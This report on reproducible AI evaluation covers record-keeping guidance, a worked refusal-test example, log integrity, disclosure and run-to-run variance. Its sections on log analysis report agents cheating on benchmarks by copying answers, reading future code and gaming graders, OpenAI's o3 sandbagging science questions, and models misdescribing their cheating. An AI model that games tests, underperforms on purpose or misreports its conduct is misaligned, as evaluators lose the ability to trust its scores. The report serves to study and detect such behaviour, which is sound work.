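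The draft has three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The last part covers topics that the Network left out. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", that is, a score for each task as well as the average, and notes that the draft treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft singles out internet access as an especially consequential setting, because a model may search for the answers. A laboratory should therefore record whether the system under test could reach the internet, even when the tasks did not require it.

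The two documents largely agree on record-keeping, but this is weaker evidence than if the two groups had reached the same view separately. The Network built its guidance on the NIST draft, and NIST (2026) wrote that the preliminary consensus among Network members reflected many of its own AI centre's efforts. The documents are therefore better read as one body of advice with wide endorsement.

UK AISI released its *Engineering Playbook* in June 2026 to help other evaluators build the systems that a testing organisation needs. The Playbook has five layers:

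- Evaluate covers the framework for running tests.
- Isolate covers the containment of risky ones.
- Connect sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call, so that the organisation can audit the calls and control their cost.
- Run covers the researcher's working platform.
- Scale covers the hosting of very large downloadable models.

The first layer centres on Inspect, the institute's free harness, which logs each evaluation in detail so that staff do not have to copy settings into a form after every run. Apollo Research dropped its own software after a three-month trial of Inspect, and METR built its evaluation platform on Inspect. These examples come from the institute's own announcement, but they show that working evaluators found the software useful. However, if many laboratories use the same harness, a fault in it could produce the same wrong result in several of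 them.

In the European Union's code of practice, Appendix 3 of the Safety and Security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the Network notes. The chapter (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025) applies only to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, not to AI systems. It would therefore not cover a bank's chatbot, though it might cover the model the chatbot runs on.

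Appendix 3 also covers elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers who sign the code must use methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must also match what likely misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. A developer could hardly demonstrate any of this without a record of what its testers tried. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* explains that documentation for these models falls under Measure 10.1, which is in the same chapter as Appendix 3. METR (2025) has released into the public domain a sample safety framework for developers that includes a part on standards for model evaluations.

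The code is voluntary, and developers may show by other means that they comply with the EU's AI Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the date from which the European Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models. A regulator may ask for proof that a result is reproducible, and the Network's guidance complements the code by listing most of the records that proof would need.

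### One test from plan to signed report

In a hypothetical example of how the records fit together, a laboratory tests whether a bank's chatbot refuses harmful requests. Each of the 200 tasks is a single request, and the laboratory runs five trials of each, producing 1,000 responses. The grader, a language model, marks each response "refused" or "answered".

The laboratory begins with **preregistration**, which means fixing the plan before seeing the data. In the Network's version, evaluators write, review and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before setting up the model for testing. The laboratory needs the chatbot to tune the prompts, so it adds the final prompts to the plan in a dated amendment before anyone runs the 200 final tasks.

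| Stage | What the laboratory records |
|---|---|
| Plan | Purpose; definition of a refusal (a partial answer counts as "answered"); 200 tasks, five trials each; one retry for a failed call; draft report with blank results; names of the author and approver |
| System under test | Model version, hosting provider, system prompt version, filters on, temperature, no internet access |
| Tasks | Task set v1.0.0: 5 for exploration, 60 for tuning, 200 for the final run, with the reason for the division |
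| Tuning | Nine ways of framing a request, with the reason for each and its effect; the seventh goes into the amended plan |
| Grader | Model version, prompt and scoring rules; agreement with human labels on 96 of 100 tuning responses |
| Debugging runs | Three short runs, labelled as such and excluded from the score |
| Final run F1 | Stopped after 310 calls (the first 62 tasks) because the provider's server was cutting responses short; 301 marked "refused" |
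| Final run F2 | 1,012 calls: 1,000 responses and 12 timeouts, each followed by one successful retry |
| Result | 941 "refused" and 59 "answered", a refusal rate of 94.1% |
| Report | Result and uncertainty, the abandoned run F1, code commit, identifier of the F2 log, date and signature |

Suppose a reader with access to the files doubts the 94.1%. The report gives the identifier of run F2, which leads to a results file with 1,000 rows. The reader counts 941 rows marked "refused", so the arithmetic is right. They then pick a row marked "answered", for task 117, trial 3. The row's identifier leads to the grader log, which contains the grader's version, the scoring rules it received and its stated reason for the mark, and to the task log, which contains the transcript.

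In this trial, the chatbot was asked how to split a cash deposit so that the bank would not report it to the authorities. It declined in its first sentence but explained the method in its third. The grader marked the response "answered", as the plan required for partial answers. A reader who finds this rule too strict can see exactly what they disagree with, and anyone can regrade the stored responses under a different rule.

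If the laboratory later decides that task 117 was faulty, it can also use the records to find every score that included the task. The chatbot answered the task in all five trials instead of refusing, so removing it changes the result to 941 refusals out of 995, or 94.6%.

The individual rows contain information that the average does not. In this run the chatbot answered 11 requests in all five trials and 4 requests in one trial each, and it refused the other 185 every time. Those 59 answers in 1,000 trials give a refusal rate of 94.1%, but so would 59 different requests that each got through once. Someone who asked each question five times would get an answer to 15 of the 200 requests (7.5%) in the actual run, compared with 59 (29.5%) in the alternative. The bank could fix the actual chatbot by studying a short list of requests, but a chatbot with 59 scattered failures would be much harder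 to fix.

Princeton University researchers make this argument about agents in general, saying that a targeted fix is possible only when an agent fails on the same tasks each time. They ran each task five times in their own study and want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They have a stake in this because they are recommending their own measurement framework, but that does not change the arithmetic. The pattern of answers also affects the uncertainty of the 94.1%, because the laboratory learns less from five trials of one request than from five different requests.

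### What becomes unanswerable when a record is missing

Suppose the laboratory recorded the model's name but not the provider, the company that hosted it. Three months later, a second laboratory tests a chatbot with the same model and system prompt and gets 89%. The two laboratories may have used different providers, and the Network warns that providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. If the first laboratory had recorded its provider, the second could repeat the test there or ask the provider what had changed. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the five-point gap comes from the hosting, the laboratories or the model.

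If the **grader version** is missing, the human check of the grader loses much of its value. The laboratory knows that some version agreed with people on 96 of 100 responses, but cannot show that the same version marked the final run. It can regrade the stored responses with a current grader, but if the score falls to 91%, it cannot rerun the old grader to find out why. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to make the grader's prompt and model version clear for any test graded by a language model.

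An evaluation should also keep records of **failed runs**. In the example, the abandoned run F1 had a refusal rate of 97.1% (301 of 310), which was better for the bank than the final 94.1%. The rate was higher because the server cut responses short, and a chatbot that declines first and helps later looks safe if it is cut off after the first sentence. The laboratory was right to discard the score but keep the record. If it had deleted F1, outsiders could not tell whether it had abandoned one run or made six attempts and reported the most convenient.

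Failed calls within a run cause a similar problem. If 40 of the 1,000 calls had failed and the laboratory had dropped them, it would have reported 910 refusals out of 960, or 94.8%. The true figure for the planned test could be anywhere from 91.0%, if the chatbot would have answered all 40 requests, to 95.0%, if it would have refused them all. A bank that requires 94% needs to know about those calls. The failures may not be random, since a provider's own filter might block the most dangerous requests and return an error. A reader can work out the range from the number of failed calls, and can look for a pattern if the record also shows which calls failed.

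### Protecting the records

A complete record is of little use if someone can change it unnoticed. The Network recommends that evaluators retain full logs, but it sets no retention period and does not ask for hashes or append-only storage. Both are ordinary computer security tools that a testing laboratory can adopt without waiting for AI-specific guidance.

**Access control** determines who can read, write or delete a record. The harness should be able to add to the log and analysts should be able to read it, but neither should be able to change existing entries. Deleting a record could require two people who did not run the test. Read access needs limits too, because the log of a refusal test contains any harmful answers the model gave.

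A **hash** is a short digital fingerprint of a file. The common function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 64 characters, and changing one letter in the file gives a completely different result. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. A laboratory can also chain the fingerprints of successive log entries. If *r*ᵢ is the *i*-th entry and *H* is the hash function, then

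*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ followed by *r*ᵢ).

Each fingerprint depends on all the entries before it. If someone edits entry 400 of 1,012, every fingerprint from the 400th onwards stops matching. A person who controls the whole system could recalculate the entire chain, so the laboratory should put the last fingerprint somewhere the laboratory cannot change it, such as in the signed report it sends to the bank.

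**Append-only storage** accepts new entries but blocks changes to old ones. A correction is added as a new entry with a date, a name and a reason, and the original stays in place, as ISO/IEC 17025 requires.

None of these tools can show that the record was complete to begin with. If the laboratory leaves out run F1 before it calculates any fingerprints, the remaining chain will still match. A gateway of the kind that UK AISI places between researchers and model providers could help by keeping a separate count of the calls. In the example, it should show 1,322 calls for the two final runs, with 310 for F1 and 1,012 for F2. If the harness log held only 1,012, an auditor would know to ask about the other 310.

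The right **retention period** depends on how long people rely on the result. ISO/IEC 17025 ties it to the laboratory's contractual obligations and sets no fixed number of years. AI test logs may be worth keeping long after the contract ends, because once the provider retires the model, nobody can regrade the responses or recalculate the score without them. But stored harmful answers are a liability until they are deleted. A laboratory could keep the full log while the chatbot is in use and for a few years afterwards in case of disputes, then delete the harmful text and keep the scores, settings and fingerprints. It could not regrade the responses after that, so the plan should include the schedule.

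### Disclosure, secrecy and gated access

Keeping a record and publishing it are separate decisions. The Canadian institute argues that evaluators should be transparent by default and disclose, at a minimum, the test's purpose and method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. Princeton University researchers go further and say that safety evaluations of agents cannot be meaningful unless transcripts are released, because a final score cannot show whether an agent broke a rule while reaching a correct answer.

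The strongest reason to withhold a transcript is that it may contain hazardous content. In the refusal test, the 59 answered requests are the most informative part of the log and would also be the most useful to a criminal. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a NIST draft (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), acknowledges that evaluation results that help a buyer judge a model can also help malicious actors. The danger is greater for tests on weapons or hacking. In the ISED post, the Canadian institute advises evaluators to keep the real questions from such tests private, but to describe how they created and checked the dataset and perhaps publish synthetic examples.

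Publishing the 200 requests can also spoil the test, since later models may train on them. Some evaluators plant a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text that helps them detect whether a dataset has entered a model's training data but does not keep it out. The Canadian institute recommends withholding part of the dataset as a control. If a later model refuses 99% of the published requests and 90% of similar unpublished ones, contamination is a likely explanation. How much to withhold is still disputed. The institute thinks only withholding a large share would substantially reduce the risk, because developers can generate similar training data from the published tasks.

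Trade secrets are the third obstacle. The bank may not want competitors to read its system prompt, and the hosting company may not want to reveal how it serves the model. Amironesei and Dunietz list trust, accountability and the protection of proprietary information among the things that public documentation can affect. This reason deserves more suspicion than the other two, because a company can use it to hide a poor result. It rarely justifies withholding the number of failed calls or the version of the grader, since neither helps a competitor.

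**Gated access** is a compromise in which different readers see different parts of the record. The ISED post distinguishes three groups: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and independent oversight organisations, and the system's developers or owners. For the refusal test, the public report could contain everything in the table above except the requests, the transcripts and the text of the system prompt. It could also include a few synthetic requests and the fingerprint of the log. A trusted reviewer could read all 1,000 transcripts on the laboratory's own computers. The bank needs the 59 harmful answers to repair its chatbot. Once it has seen the requests that produced them, it can block those requests individually, so the laboratory should replace them before the next test.

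Appendix 3 of the EU code requires developers, with some exceptions, to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), those evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality protocols, and in return they get access that includes the model's internal activations and versions with the fewest safety measures. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST instead protects the test tasks by testing voluntarily submitted models on data their developers have not seen. NIST planned to begin with a small number of models and tasks, and cautioned against reading too much into early results.

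Under gated access, the public still has to trust reviewers, who may depend on the laboratory or the developer for future invitations. Reviewers can reduce the trust required by publishing who chose them, what they could see and what they checked. They can confirm that the fingerprint of the log they read matches the one in the public report, then trace a random sample of rows back to their transcripts. If 5% of the 1,000 rows were wrong, a sample of 50 would miss every error only about 7% of the time, and a sample of 100 less than 1% of the time.

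## What examination of evaluation logs has found

A score records only whether the grader accepted the final output. Researchers who examined the logs have found agents that passed without doing the task and agents that failed because of a fault in the test. Kirgis and colleagues, including staff of UK AISI and Apollo Research, collected such cases and sorted them by cause.

Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of logs from prominent agent benchmarks and leaderboards, then checked the patterns they saw against problems reported by Apollo Research, METR, UK AISI and CAISI. Some of them work for two of those four organisations, so the check was not entirely independent. Their taxonomy has three branches: scores that misstate what an agent can do, capabilities that do not carry over to real use, and good scores that hide dangerous conduct. As an example of the third, they cite a test of web agents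 in which the agents broke the policy they were supposed to follow in nearly 40% of successful tasks.

### Scores that were too high

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, a total of 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They used a language model to help examine the logs of four benchmarks and found that some agents had looked up the benchmark online and copied its answers instead of solving the tasks. After paying for the runs, they also discovered that one scaffold had data leakage, which invalidated its results, so they excluded it.

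CAISI searched its old logs for evaluation cheating, which NIST defines as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the tester implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. The definition does not require an intent to deceive. In "solution contamination," the agent gets information that reveals the solution. In "grader gaming," it satisfies the automatic grader without doing what the task intended.

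| Benchmark | What the agent should do | What it did instead | Share of logs where cheating produced a pass (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve hacking puzzles | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair faults in real software | Read a later version that contained the repair | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair faults in real software | Passed the checks without a real repair | 0.2% |
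| CVE-Bench (CAISI's private version) | Attack a server through a specified weakness | Caused the required effect by another route | 4.8% |

These percentages combine several models, which can hide large differences between them. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI had one log from each of five models for each of 498 tasks. All five cases of passing the checks without a real repair came from OpenAI's o4-mini, so its rate was 1% and the other models' rate was zero. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in particular tasks, which suggests that fixing a few tasks would remove much of the problem.

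Attempts to cheat were far more common than successes. Every model in CAISI's Cybench logs tried at least once to guess an answer, and no guess was right. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked for cheating in its hacking tests attempted it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for one of them, GPT-5.4. That figure counts attempts, so comparing it with CAISI's 0.3% does not show that cheating has grown.

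Asking a model about its behaviour afterwards is a poor substitute for reading the log. When UK AISI asked models that had cheated, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. The institute therefore has people review the logs of its published capability evaluations, and it knows of no successful cheating in the results it has reported.

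A laboratory that finds cheating must decide how to score it. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. The higher figure is outside the range in which METR considers its test reliable.

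Kirgis and colleagues argue against using the higher figure, which counts a task as solved however the agent got there, because a benchmark is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, and a shortcut may not survive a small change in the scaffold or environment. That seems right for a shortcut that exists only in the test. If real attackers could use the same route, however, the pass is some evidence of danger, and the laboratory should report it separately.

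### Scores that were too low

Graders usually count a refusal as a failure, which makes an unwilling model look incapable. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 logs from nine models that each attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times. About 30% of the logs from one anonymous model, B4, were around 800 messages long. In those logs, 95% of the model's messages were variations on an apology and refusal, which it usually entered through the tool for submitting answers. UK AISI noticed the problem in a simple plot of log lengths. It concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve tasks it had never tried.

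Faulty tools can also lower scores. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which tool errors accounted for more than half of failed tasks, and a hacking test on which researchers raised performance by 10% just by installing missing software packages. Instructions can keep agents from answering. Kapoor and colleagues found that the prompt in AssistantBench, a test of web research, told agents not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 then withheld answers even when it had found the right information, because it was unsure the information was sufficient.

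An agent can also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. From the score alone, this would look the same as not knowing the answers. Apollo Research found logs in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer science questions incorrectly because scoring too well would count against it.

Grading faults caused two of the clearest cases of underestimation. A scoring bug in HCAST, METR's set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the computations in published research. Its grader accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, which led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

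Kirgis and colleagues take these two figures from posts on X by METR and by Kapoor, and do not say whether they are relative reductions or percentage points. If the correct score were 50%, a 16% relative underestimate would give 42%, while a 16-point underestimate would give 34%. The cases show that a grading fault can change a score enough to matter, but the percentages are not a sound basis for adjusting other results.

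### An airline test in which half the tasks were faulty

Kirgis and colleagues also did their own log analysis, on τ-Bench Airline. The software company Sierra designed this benchmark to measure how reliably an agent can handle customer service. The agent must talk to a customer played by a language model, look up and change bookings in a database, and follow the airline's written policy. The benchmark has 50 tasks. The researchers examined results from 13 models, all with the same simple scaffold.

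Their measure was **pass^5**, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all five of five attempts, averaged over tasks. If the agent attempts task *i* a total of *n*ᵢ times and succeeds *c*ᵢ times, then for *T* tasks

pass^5 = (1/*T*) × Σ [C(*c*ᵢ, 5) / C(*n*ᵢ, 5)],

where C(*a*, 5) is the number of ways to choose five attempts from *a*. With exactly five attempts, a task counts as 1 if every attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. The measure is demanding: an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task would score only about 33%. The hypothetical bank chatbot would have a pass^5 of 92.5% (185 of 200 requests), slightly below its average refusal rate.

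The researchers first looked for tasks that agents almost never passed (under 5% success) and tasks on which more capable agents did relatively worse. Either pattern suggests that the task is faulty. They used these tasks to write a rubric, a step-by-step rule for deciding whether the agent or the test was at fault. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the rubric to the logs, and the researchers then checked each task themselves.

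Of the 50 tasks, 25 were judged faulty. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy, so an agent that obeyed the policy failed. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and the other eight had errors in the database or grading. In one of these, the flight date in the booking differed from the date in the database.

After Kirgis and colleagues excluded the faulty tasks, average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They write that performance was under-elicited by nearly 50%, meaning that the original figure was 48% below the corrected one. The term "under-elicited" is slightly confusing here, since they removed tasks that the agents had little chance of passing and did not improve the prompts or tools.

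The average pass^5 was 20.8% on all 50 tasks, equivalent to 10.4 tasks, and 40.0% on the 25 tasks left after exclusions, equivalent to 10. The 25 excluded tasks therefore contributed only 0.4 of a task, an average pass^5 of about 1.6%. Removing them nearly doubled the average because it halved the number of tasks while barely reducing the total passed.

The search also could not find wrongful passes, only wrongful failures, because under the rubric the language models were to stop if the grader had passed the run. The corrected 40.0% could still be too high if some of the remaining tasks reward an agent for the wrong behaviour.

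The main finding has good independent support, however. After finishing their analysis, Kirgis and colleagues learned that a team at Amazon had already checked the benchmark and flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among the 25. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, but a laboratory that used Amazon's list would probably get a somewhat different corrected score.

A second analysis looked at behaviour that pass^5 missed. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to press the agent for something the policy forbade, such as an undeserved refund. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. An airline that chose between them on pass^5 alone would not see this difference. The factor of four is less certain than the fault count because it is based on few tasks and on a language model's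 judgement of when persuasion caused the breach.

### The missing denominator

Researchers chose to study these benchmarks because the logs were available or the scores looked odd, so the cases are not a random sample. The τ-Bench findings therefore don't show that half of all evaluation tasks are faulty. An evaluation may have no published faults because it is sound or because nobody has read its logs.

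The same caution applies to the percentages from government testers. CAISI had collected its logs for other purposes, and the models and numbers of runs varied between benchmarks. It warns that its figures show what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. To estimate how common faults are across evaluations in general, researchers would have to list the evaluations that laboratories run, including private ones, draw a random sample and read every sampled log with the same validated method, which none of these studies did.

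### Seven steps for reading logs at scale

Even one laboratory usually has more log text than people can read. Many of UK AISI's 6,390 logs were more than 10,000 words long. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes how to build a **scanner**, an automated method for detecting a pattern in logs. The group that wrote it includes staff of UK AISI, CAISI and METR. Its example concerns refusals on Cybench's hacking tasks.

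1. **Define the purpose.** The researchers had run 40 tasks ten times each and wanted to know whether any fault made the results invalid.
2. **Prepare a database.** They collected the logs, removed empty and incomplete runs, and put the labels into a common format.
3. **Explore the logs.** Scores were unexpectedly low, so they read some low-scoring runs. Several agents had declined important steps as too dangerous or had stopped halfway.
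4. **Refine the question.** "Can we trust this evaluation?" became a question about whether refusals had caused the failures. They listed signs of refusal, both direct ("I'm not able to") and indirect, such as wandering off the topic.
5. **Develop the scanner.** A language model read each whole log and chose one of four labels: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal or critical refusal.
6. **Validate the scanner.** They compared its labels with a person's.
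7. **Use the results.** They counted refusals for each model. A laboratory could also rerun the affected tasks.

Before they built the scanner, the researchers searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and found a few refusals. When they read the logs, they saw that the search had missed others because models worded their refusals in varied ways, some without any of the obvious words. A longer list of words would not have solved this, because an agent that calls a solvable task unsolvable and gives up may never use the language of refusal.

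Keyword search worked for UK AISI in an earlier study, where a single stock phrase appeared in 30% of B4's logs. It takes little effort and is worth trying first, but a low count may only mean that the model phrases its refusals differently.

The language-model scanner also sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading the log, until the researchers made its instructions clearer. They had it read whole logs because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. UK AISI, however, had found that its own scanner was more reliable when it read one message at a time. How much of a log a scanner should read at once probably depends on what the laboratory is looking for. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that much of the advice in this field comes from informal experience.

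### How accurate the scanners are

To validate a scanner, people label a sample of logs, preferably without seeing the scanner's answers, and the laboratory compares their labels with the scanner's. **Precision** is the share of the scanner's detections that people confirm, and **recall** is the share of real cases that the scanner finds. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), equals 1 only when there are no false alarms and no misses.

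| Scanner | What it looked for | Sample | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Kirgis and colleagues) | Faulty airline tasks | 50 tasks | 66% | 92% | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Kirgis and colleagues) | Faulty airline tasks | 50 tasks | 73% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Refusal scanner (Dubois and colleagues) | Refusals in hacking tasks | 400 logs | Not reported | Not reported | 0.998 |

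The refusal scanner's F1 score is consistent with about one wrong yes-or-no label in 400. When choosing among all four labels, it was correct 99.0% of the time. The gap between the scanners is not surprising, because refusal is relatively easy to recognise, whereas deciding whether an answer key contradicts an airline's policy takes more judgement.

The 0.998 warrants some caution. One researcher supplied the human labels. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner model but attributes the scores to Claude Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model achieved them. After reviewing the results, the researchers also widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include agents that abandon a task as unsolvable, and compared the new version with their validation set again. A final check on logs not used in the revision would have provided stronger evidence.

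A scanner that scores well in validation can also produce mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a scanner finds 95% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. On a validation set of 200 cheating and 200 honest runs, it makes 190 correct detections and four false alarms, a precision of 98%. If the laboratory then applies it to 10,000 logs, of which 100 contain cheating, it finds 95 of those but also flags 198 honest runs. Its precision falls to 32%, meaning that about two in three detections are wrong.

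CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that three language models gave each log a confidence score from 1 to 10, and the tool reported a detection if the average was at least 5. People then checked every reported case of successful cheating. Their checks remove false alarms but cannot recover cases the tool missed, so CAISI's percentages are lower bounds.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that it helped to start with "overzealous" AI reviewers that flagged too much, then narrow the rubric after people had read the results. The reviewers also became much more reliable when they could compare the agent's solution with the intended one. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* says that CAISI contributed several of its practices to the paper by Dubois and colleagues, so the similar advice in that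 paper does not independently confirm CAISI's.

### Would better tests make log reading unnecessary?

Most of the faults described here are defects in tests, so the natural remedy is better tests. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline and restricts internet access in hacking tests, and it has added missing rules and clarified ambiguous ones. Tests can also be designed to measure cheating. If a task is impossible, a pass is evidence of cheating, whether or not anyone reads the log. NIST describes how researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that some leading models cheated on a majority of them.

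Kirgis and colleagues answer that designers cannot foresee every shortcut, particularly as tasks get longer and agents more capable. CAISI's experience supports them, since it learned which loopholes to close by reading logs. Closing loopholes can also have drawbacks. Agents in CAISI's tests mostly used the internet to install software, as a human programmer would, so banning all access could make a capable agent look weak. A laboratory has to know how agents use the internet before it can decide how much access to remove. The argument for reading logs is weaker for a multiple-choice test without tools, where there are fewer ways to cheat and a small sample of logs may be enough.

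Automated scanners also make mistakes. A laboratory that uses a second language model to check its grader may need a third to check the second. Scanning also costs money that the laboratory could spend on more tasks or more trials.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that spotting a specified behaviour in a log is much easier than completing a long task, so a model that performs poorly as an agent can still read logs competently. They also argue that reading a few logs closely is worth more than the extra runs the same money would buy, though they do not measure this. Searching logs can be affordable. UK AISI paid about £30, or roughly 33p a log, to search 90 long logs for one kind of statement.

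Human labels remove the need to check one scanner with another, provided the laboratory uses them to correct the scanner's results. If Kirgis and colleagues had excluded every airline task that GPT-5 flagged, they would have discarded 12 sound tasks and 23 faulty ones, and left two faulty tasks in the test.

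## How much results vary within one laboratory

A laboratory that has read its logs and repaired the faults will still get a different score when it repeats a test. Researchers measure the size of the difference by running the same test many times, or by changing one condition and holding the others fixed. The score can change with:

- **the tasks**, because another set of requests written to the same specification would be slightly easier or harder
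- **the model's randomness**, because the model may refuse a request in one trial and answer it in the next
- **the prompt wording**, because a paraphrase can change the response
- **the scaffold**, because its tools and control loop limit what an agent can do
- **the token budget**, a cap on the tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may process, because it can end a run early
- **the serving provider**, because companies run the same model on different hardware and software
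- **the grader**, because two graders may label one response differently.

### Temperature zero does not make runs identical

Many testers set the temperature to zero so that the model always chooses its most probable next token, but repeated runs can still differ. Computers round numbers, and a rounded sum can depend on the order of addition. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when servers process several requests together in a batch, they add numbers in a different order than when they process a request alone. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that the calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but the user does not control which batch a request joins.

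The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which token a model picks when two are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run of the same question, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from that word on.

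Yuan and colleagues tested four small models at temperature zero under 12 hardware and batch settings. One reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME'24 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points with BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and zero with a 32-bit format. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points corresponds to fewer than three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation with BF16 was 1.04 points.

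The length of the model's AIME'24 answers also varied, with a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens under a limit of 32,768. A lower limit could therefore cut off some runs but not others. The experiment also gives some idea of how changing providers might affect results, although providers can differ in more than hardware and batch size.

A laboratory that hosts the model itself can remove this variation. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab ran a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. With software that gives the same result regardless of the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% with its version of such software. According to *GYROval*, commercial services do not currently guarantee identical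 outputs.

Even where temperature zero works, it may be the wrong setting. *GYROval* relays a warning from Miller, who has written on the statistics of model evaluation, that it can increase the variance between questions and shift the expected score. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12. At temperature zero the model always gives its preferred answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong, and the variance rises to 1/4. Running more trials of the same questions does not reduce this variance. If the chances are instead spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the expected score rises from 2/3 to 3/4 at temperature zero, because the model now always gets right any question it used to get right more than half the time.

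Test results at temperature zero accurately show how a chatbot behaves only if the chatbot also runs at temperature zero. Otherwise, the laboratory should use the chatbot's own temperature setting and repeat the trials.

### Repeated refusal tests

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request 20 times, once for every combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (a seed fixes the sequence of random choices). A grader labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 runs. The share was 5–12% across the five runs at temperature zero and 13–24% across the five at temperature 1.0.

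Most of the instability came from borderline requests. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. By this measure, 89% of requests about copyright were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking. A laboratory could save money by running a few trials of every request and then more of those that gave mixed results, as long as it plans this beforehand and accounts for it in the analysis.

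For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label of five responses 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. However, the majority label is of little use against an attacker who can retry. Across the four models, 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request produced at least one compliant response in 20 trials. For those 454, the median expected number of attempts before the first compliance was two.

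Larsen's results also depend on the grader. The refusal rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 83.1% when Llama 3.1 70B graded its responses and 79.3% when Claude 3.5 Haiku graded the same responses. Larsen had no human labels to establish which grader was more accurate. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, but Haiku labeled the identical responses inconsistently for nine of those requests. The grader therefore caused some of the instability that Larsen reports. All four tested models are small, and larger ones may be more consistent.

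### Agents and their scaffolds

Agents take many steps, so a small early difference can change the rest of the run. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. It tested three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings on the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, running each combination ten times for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce this spread. If a developer runs an old and a new model once each and finds a two-point improvement, the difference may be only random variation.

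Changing the scaffold had a much larger effect on one of the models:

| Model | Success with nano-agent | Success with R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |

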